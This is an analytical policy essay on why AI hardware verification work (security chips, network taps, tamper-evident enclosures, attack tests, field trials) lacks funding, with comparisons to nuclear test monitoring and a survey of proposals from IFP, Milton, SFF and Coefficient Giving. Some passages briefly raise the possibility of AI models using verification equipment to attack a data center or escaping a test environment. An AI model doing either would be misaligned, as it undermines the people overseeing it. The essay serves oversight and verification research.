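States owned the bombs and the test sites, so Wade could phone the manager in Nevada and tell him to send a drilling rig to Kazakhstan, and the Soviet government could decide to open Semipalatinsk. Most of the important AI chips belong to companies. A government that wants to hold a joint experiment in a leading data center has to persuade the owner, pay it or pass a law, and the owner may fear its competitors more than the foreign inspectors.

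Seismic waves also cross borders. When France exploded a bomb under Algeria in May 1962, several of the new American stations recorded it without French help. The United States wanted to know about foreign weapons tests whether or not a treaty followed, so the Defense Department had a reason to keep paying for Vela after 1963. Satellite images may show a data center's cooling equipment, but they cannot show which model the chips are training. Most AI verification devices produce no information until the other side lets them in, so a defense ministry has less reason to buy them in advance. The nearest equivalent to Vela is IFP's proposal that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without cooperation, but the success of those methods would not show that taps or enclosures work.

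The Joint Verification Experiment is a closer match in this respect, since CORRTEX also needed access to the other side's site and could have revealed design secrets along with the size of the explosion. But CORRTEX measured an event that both sides had announced, at a known place, and that lasted a fraction of a second, while an AI inspector would have to watch thousands of machines for months.

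AI verification equipment would also become outdated faster than seismographs. A seismograph station can record for decades because the rock beneath it hardly changes, but operators replace AI chips every two or three years and rewrite their software much more often. A single large appropriation like Vela's would pay for one or two generations of devices, and later generations would need new funding.

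## Why these steps lack money and what has been proposed

One explanation for the shortage of money is that governments paid for most nuclear verification research once treaty talks had begun, and no government has opened talks on a treaty that would need taps in AI data centers. People in the field offer other explanations, but most of them are raising funds themselves, and an explanation that fits one of the three steps may not fit the other two.

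### The missing customer

Chip companies start production runs when they have orders, and a verification chip would get orders only after governments had agreed on rules and on a device to check compliance. The lack of a buyer therefore largely explains the shortage of money for custom chips. It explains less of the shortage for attack tests, since testers can attack a prototype that will never go on sale. It explains even less of the shortage for field trials, since Lucid found a host for its testbed without any treaty.

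IFP argues that customers already exist. AI developers want to prove claims about their models without handing the models over, data center owners want to prove that nobody has altered a client's job, and clients want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. IFP compares the AI market to the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers held back because they could not tell how worn the cars were. Lucid's $13 million seed round suggests that investors agree. But these customers would pay only for protection against a minimal adversary.

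Verification devices lack buyers partly because of a circular problem. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Few governments would sign an agreement on those terms, and until they sign one, nobody will order the devices that would make such measures unnecessary.

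### Hardware, teams and grantmakers

The price of hardware explains the lack of funding best for large field trials, where the 480 servers needed to measure false alarms properly would cost $144 million. Price also holds back attack tests on the newest equipment, because testers may destroy a rack that costs more than $3 million. It explains little about the lack of funding for custom chips, where most of the money would go on salaries. Whether these prices are an obstacle also depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in August 2026 alone, more than twice the price of the 480 servers.

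Coefficient Giving blames a lack of applicants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a forum post from before its current call for founders, the head of its AI governance team listed technology for verifying international AI treaties among the gaps in the field, and attributed most such gaps to funders not receiving promising applications. *Project Tailwind*, the page that introduces the call, also names top talent as the bottleneck.

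Another Coefficient post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says the shortage is of grantmakers rather than founders. It reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, and that most of this is waiting for a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects and recruit founders. Each time, Coefficient was recruiting for the role it called scarce, so neither claim is disinterested, though both could be true. Hardware verification needs grantmakers to define missing projects, find people to run them and persuade those people to take the money, which takes much longer than reading applications. Few grantmakers can judge a tamper-evident enclosure or a chip budget.

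The 2024 FlexHEG round is evidence against a general shortage of teams, because SFF found enough teams building small prototypes to spend its whole budget. But none of the nine grants named attack testing as its purpose, and many of the best attackers work for governments, so a shortage of people explains the lack of attack tests better than it explains the other gaps. The explanation fits custom chips second best, because plenty of engineers can design a chip but most already have well-paid jobs. Higher pay could solve much of that problem, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages founders to budget for salaries that compete for top talent.

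### Retrofits, chipmakers and waiting for others

Some funders prefer devices that fit existing servers, as Longview did in 2025. This preference can explain the lack of money for custom chips, but not for attack tests, which Longview explicitly requested, or for field trials, which retrofits need at least as much as new chips do. Coefficient has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while a security chip started in early 2027 would probably be ready in 2030 or 2031. It is reasonable, rather than neglectful, for a funder who expects such fast progress to decline to pay for a tapeout.

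Chipmakers' reluctance matters most for security features inside the AI chip, which outsiders cannot add. It may also slow tests of enclosures around current GPUs, because testers may need the designers' help. The evidence for this reluctance is mostly indirect, namely that few of the chipmakers' customers want a device that reports on them. Chipmakers do support other safety work. Manifund notes that in October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But Nvidia can donate computing time without changing its products or letting testers drill into them.

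A law could overcome this reluctance without a treaty. IFP wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to verify their location so that smuggling is easier to detect. Chipmakers would then have to develop one verification feature for their own products, though it would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

Milton thinks the field suffers from a first-mover problem and a bystander effect. He counts fewer than a dozen projects, although prominent figures in government, industry and universities called for verification technology as early as 2020 and AI developers have described it in blog posts. A subsidy would help if the first organization to act pays costs that later ones avoid, but if everyone assumes that someone else will act, somebody has to be put in charge. IFP leans toward the second remedy and says that no organization currently has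 a mandate to make sure the technology is ready.

The incentive to wait for others to go first best explains the lack of funding for field trials. The first cloud company to host a trial would have to deal with the interruptions, while its competitors could read the results without hosting one. Yet Milton also tells the British government that early entrants gain disproportionate influence. Both can be true if the country gains the influence while the company bears the burden, but the company would then have good reason to wait.

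Distrust of anything built by one government explains the least about the present funding gap. It could make governments hesitate to develop a shared chip or run the final attack tests alone. But it doesn't explain why private donors hold back, since a device from a charity should arouse less suspicion. Donors may even have an advantage, as the NRDC did when it put seismic stations in Kazakhstan against the wishes of the American government. Distrust will matter more once a device is finished and a rival has to decide whether to accept it.

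### The case for holding back

These explanations assume that the lack of funding is a mistake. Funders may instead have decided that the devices are unlikely to be worth the money, and they could have several good reasons for this.

The devices may not work. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and Cankaya thinks that nobody can certify a complex chip as free of planted flaws. A government that trusts a compromised tap is worse off than one that knows it cannot see what its rival is doing. This is a strong argument against paying for a tapeout or a large installation now, but it supports paying for attack tests, which are the cheapest way to find out whether the devices work. A funder who worried mainly about failure would hire five testers for $1 million a year before spending $3 million to $10 million on a chip.

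Governments could also use the devices for surveillance or control, although advocates design them to reveal as little as possible and IFP presents them as an alternative to intrusive oversight. The processor described in IFP's essay would accept new rules after installation and could enforce them, and the enclosure would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. A government that controlled the updates could use this equipment to block AI models it disliked or demand reports on what customers were asking. Requiring several parties to sign each update, as Petrie and Aarne propose, prevents one party from acting alone but would not help if they all wanted the same surveillance. IFP also suggests that exporters could keep fine-grained control over how chips are used abroad, which might well give foreign buyers a reason to buy elsewhere.

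IFP says that policies should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The risk of misuse is smaller with a network tap, which cannot stop a computation, although its records may include private conversations. A bench test carries almost no such risk. For a field trial, the risk is a reason to decide beforehand what the devices will record, who will hold the keys and when the records will be deleted.

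Finally, there may never be demand for the devices. IFP does not claim that governments should slow AI research today, and it thinks the threat of legal action could hold companies within one country to rules without new technology. It also notes that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had seen no recent speedup in capabilities as of August 2026. If automated research turns out to be less dangerous than critics fear, governments may never need an agreement about it.

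Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will want an agreement that depends on these devices, and a one-in-three chance that IFP's proposed $30 million program produces a working prototype. The program breaks even if the prototype would be worth $1.8 billion to governments that want such an agreement. That is a low threshold for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it is harder to meet if the chance of an agreement is 0.1%. The program would also have to be a better use of the $30 million than the alternatives. Coefficient says it expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones.

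### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. In the passage Milton quotes, they wrote that "today, the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this across the industry.

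IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim, though with much uncertainty. The other two rest more on qualitative arguments, and IFP says the letter gave no specific justification for any of the three. IFP also calls the letter's request broad enough to cover many different policies.

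The letter is still good evidence of demand because its signatories work for companies that would have to host the devices. But their employers did not sign it, and engineers cannot offer a data center for a trial.

Some money arrived in the following months. Coefficient opened Project Tailwind on September 9, and the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers verification, started on September 14. Lucid's investment came in November. The timing does not show that the letter caused any of this. Coefficient attributed its growth to the prospect of transformative AI arriving sooner and new donors entering the field, and did not mention the letter. SFF's large 2026 main round cannot have been a response to the letter, because applications closed in April. Manifund lists no new grant for hardware verification from any of these funders, so Lucid's $13 million is the only sum known to have reached a company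 that builds such devices.

If 1,300 signatories had each given $10,000, they would have raised $13 million, about as much as Milton thinks the world may have spent on the subject so far.

### The proposals

Two of the proposals below, the SFF prize and Project Tailwind, were open to applicants by November 1, 2026. Manifund's bulletin from that day contains no sign that a government had adopted any of the others, but it mainly covers philanthropists, so a decision inside an agency might not appear in it.

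| Proposal | Gap it could fill | Who would pay | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification consortium (IFP) | All three, through grants | US government, companies and philanthropists | Proposed |
| Shared testbeds (IFP) | Attack tests | AI and cloud companies, by donating hardware | Proposed |
| Small prizes (IFP) | None directly | Philanthropists, possibly with federal money | Proposed |
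| Grand challenge (IFP) | Attack tests and part of field trials | Philanthropists, with donated hardware | Proposed |
| Verifiable data center (IFP) | Field trials | Companies and nonprofits | Proposed |
| DARPA and NSF programs (IFP) | Any, depending on the design | US government | Proposed; an existing joint program covers other subjects |
| Focused research organization (IFP) | Custom chips | Government, philanthropists or both | Proposed; Longview offered a seed grant in 2025 |
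| Team at the UK AI Security Institute (Milton) | Attack tests and joint trials | British government | Proposed |
| Inspection prize (SFF) | None directly | Jaan Tallinn and other donors | Open; no award reported |
| Project Tailwind (Coefficient) | Any, if a founder applies | Coefficient | Open; no verification grant reported |

### The Institute for Progress plan

In its August 2026 report, IFP proposed an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC. Companies would lead it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models. AIVEC would decide what governments and companies want to verify about AI work, and by when, then give grants to technical teams and check that they stay on schedule. It would also advise American diplomats on what an agreement could realistically cover.

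IFP says philanthropists could set up AIVEC without government involvement. It prefers to involve CAISI because rival AI companies may not cooperate closely otherwise, the government knows what an international agreement would have to check, and an official role would build confidence in the technology. CAISI might be too small to take on the work. IFP earlier recommended that CAISI have a staff of 184, and it wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which it calls a minimum for CAISI's wider duties. IFP thanks Baker and Milton, who describe the gaps, for comments on the report, so its plan is not independent of them.

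Testbeds are the most practical part of the plan. AIVEC would collect donated hardware from AI and cloud companies, agree on specifications, and let government, company and nonprofit teams alter or break the equipment. This would remove the main hardware cost of an attack test. However, donors might offer older servers, which would leave the newest racks unexamined.

**Small prizes** would go to whoever solved a well-defined problem. A 2010 law lets federal agencies run such contests with private money if they give donors no special treatment. IFP suggests a prize for identifying, from power use and similar readings, whether a data center is training a model or running a finished one. Early evidence suggests this is easy when the operator isn't hiding anything, so IFP would reward methods that still work when the operator tampers with the readings. IFP also suggests a prize for work on zero-knowledge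 proofs, the cryptographic technique that ZPrize contestants sped up.

IFP's evidence for prizes comes from that contest. Besides the average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, one category improved by up to 150 times, and entrants had to publish their code. That is a good result for about $4 million, roughly the size of the 2024 FlexHEG round. But blockchain companies were paying for the same research, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. IFP still calls the cost of such proofs unacceptable for leading AI models and does not say how much further it must fall. A prize also pays nothing until someone succeeds, which suits software that one programmer can write on a laptop, but few teams would spend millions of dollars on a chip in the hope of winning.

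**The grand challenge** would give selected teams, such as national AI institutes and companies, a budget and a small cluster each, and organize it as follows:

1. AIVEC asks AI companies and governments which agreements they might want.
2. Judges review the proposed verification systems on paper and choose the best teams.
3. The teams run real AI work and make mock agreements with one another, for example to run finished models without training new ones, or to answer no questions about making viruses more dangerous.
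4. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team broke one.

IFP says that Lucid and others are already developing the idea. Five teams with 13 servers each would need about $20 million of hardware, so IFP wants companies to donate it. The organizers would also need a way to confirm cheating that nobody detected, such as having each team give the judges a sealed description of its violation beforehand.

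The challenge would be better at finding flaws than at measuring deterrence. Contestants would cheat more readily than states because they would lose only a prize if caught, while a government would lose an agreement and perhaps an ally. The challenge would also be only a partial field trial, because the contestants' clusters would run real workloads but without paying customers or the synchronized jobs of a frontier developer.

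IFP's proposed verifiable data center comes closest to filling the field-trial gap. Companies and nonprofits would build the site, which intelligence agencies would then attack, and IFP expects to need several pilots. IFP doesn't estimate the cost, but it cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof-of-concept data center secure enough to protect models from foreign governments. IFP wants the secure data center to be a separate building, because some verification equipment could give spies, or the AI models themselves, new ways to attack a site. Operators could fairly raise the same objection to a trial.

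IFP also wants DARPA to fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. The foundation would not need new money from Congress, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for its X-Labs program. The closest existing program is the two agencies' AI Forge. Its listed subjects do not include verification, and its typical award would cover half the price of one rack-scale system.

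IFP published a budget for only one form of this work, the $30 million prototype, which either a program like DARPA's or a focused research organization could build. The prototype is meant to reach readiness level 5 or 6, meaning that it works in a realistic environment. IFP's target is more believable than SFF's 2024 target because it comes with seven times the money and three times as long to reach a slightly easier goal.

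IFP thinks a DARPA-style program with competing teams would be better for testing several ideas, while a single organization would be faster and more focused. Competing teams seem preferable while researchers still disagree about whether rivals can share a trusted chip, because a single organization would have to commit to one answer at the start. Either version would have to recruit most of its staff from outside the field, because $30 million would employ about 50 engineers for three years, and IFP thinks about 50 people work on the subject worldwide.

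### A British team and private prizes

Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to set up a verification team. After reviewing existing pilots, the team would ask AI developers which projects they most want, start a grant round and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. He says a modest project, for example one of £10 million, would put Britain in the lead. At £150,000 per engineer per year, that would pay for 22 engineers for three years, more than the 15 he counts worldwide. He also wants Britain to start international talks on the technology, hold joint experiments in 2027 and put the subject on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva.

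Milton would let philanthropists or ARIA share the cost of the grants. The institute has done something similar with its Alignment Project, which Manifund describes as a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A verification fund could do the same, but the companies would be paying to develop checks on themselves, so it would need a rule, like the one in the American prize law, that donors get no special treatment.

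SFF's prize instead offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which competitors would help examine one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security problems, such as leaks or an AI system escaping its test environment, before a company deploys a model. According to Manifund, Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. If others gave $10 million, the total would reach $20 million.

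The prize has no deadline, and SFF will also consider grants to help companies prepare. The prize would not pay for a chip, or for attacking or trialling a device. But negotiating access is one of the hardest parts of a field trial, and a company that had already let a competitor's staff inspect its systems might find a network tap easier to accept.

Project Tailwind offers the most money. Its first funding level, $200,000 to $2 million, would cover Petrie and Aarne's study of whether existing network cards are good enough, or a year's work by a small team of attackers. The second, up to $20 million, would cover designing a security chip and making samples. The third can exceed $200 million, enough for a field trial on hundreds of servers.

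Coefficient does not mention verification in its introduction to the call or its answers to founders. It lists the initiatives it wants on a separate page but also accepts other ideas, so verification projects would not be ruled out even if the list omits them. It is especially interested in people who have built complex hardware or tested the security of systems by attacking them, and in an earlier forum post it named treaty verification as a gap.

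The companies already doing this work may find it harder to apply. Coefficient says it is best placed to fund nonprofits and expects to support a for-profit company only if it is a public-benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Companies received 74% of the 2024 FlexHEG round. Any that are not public-benefit corporations would have to change their legal form, set up a nonprofit or leave the opportunity to new applicants.
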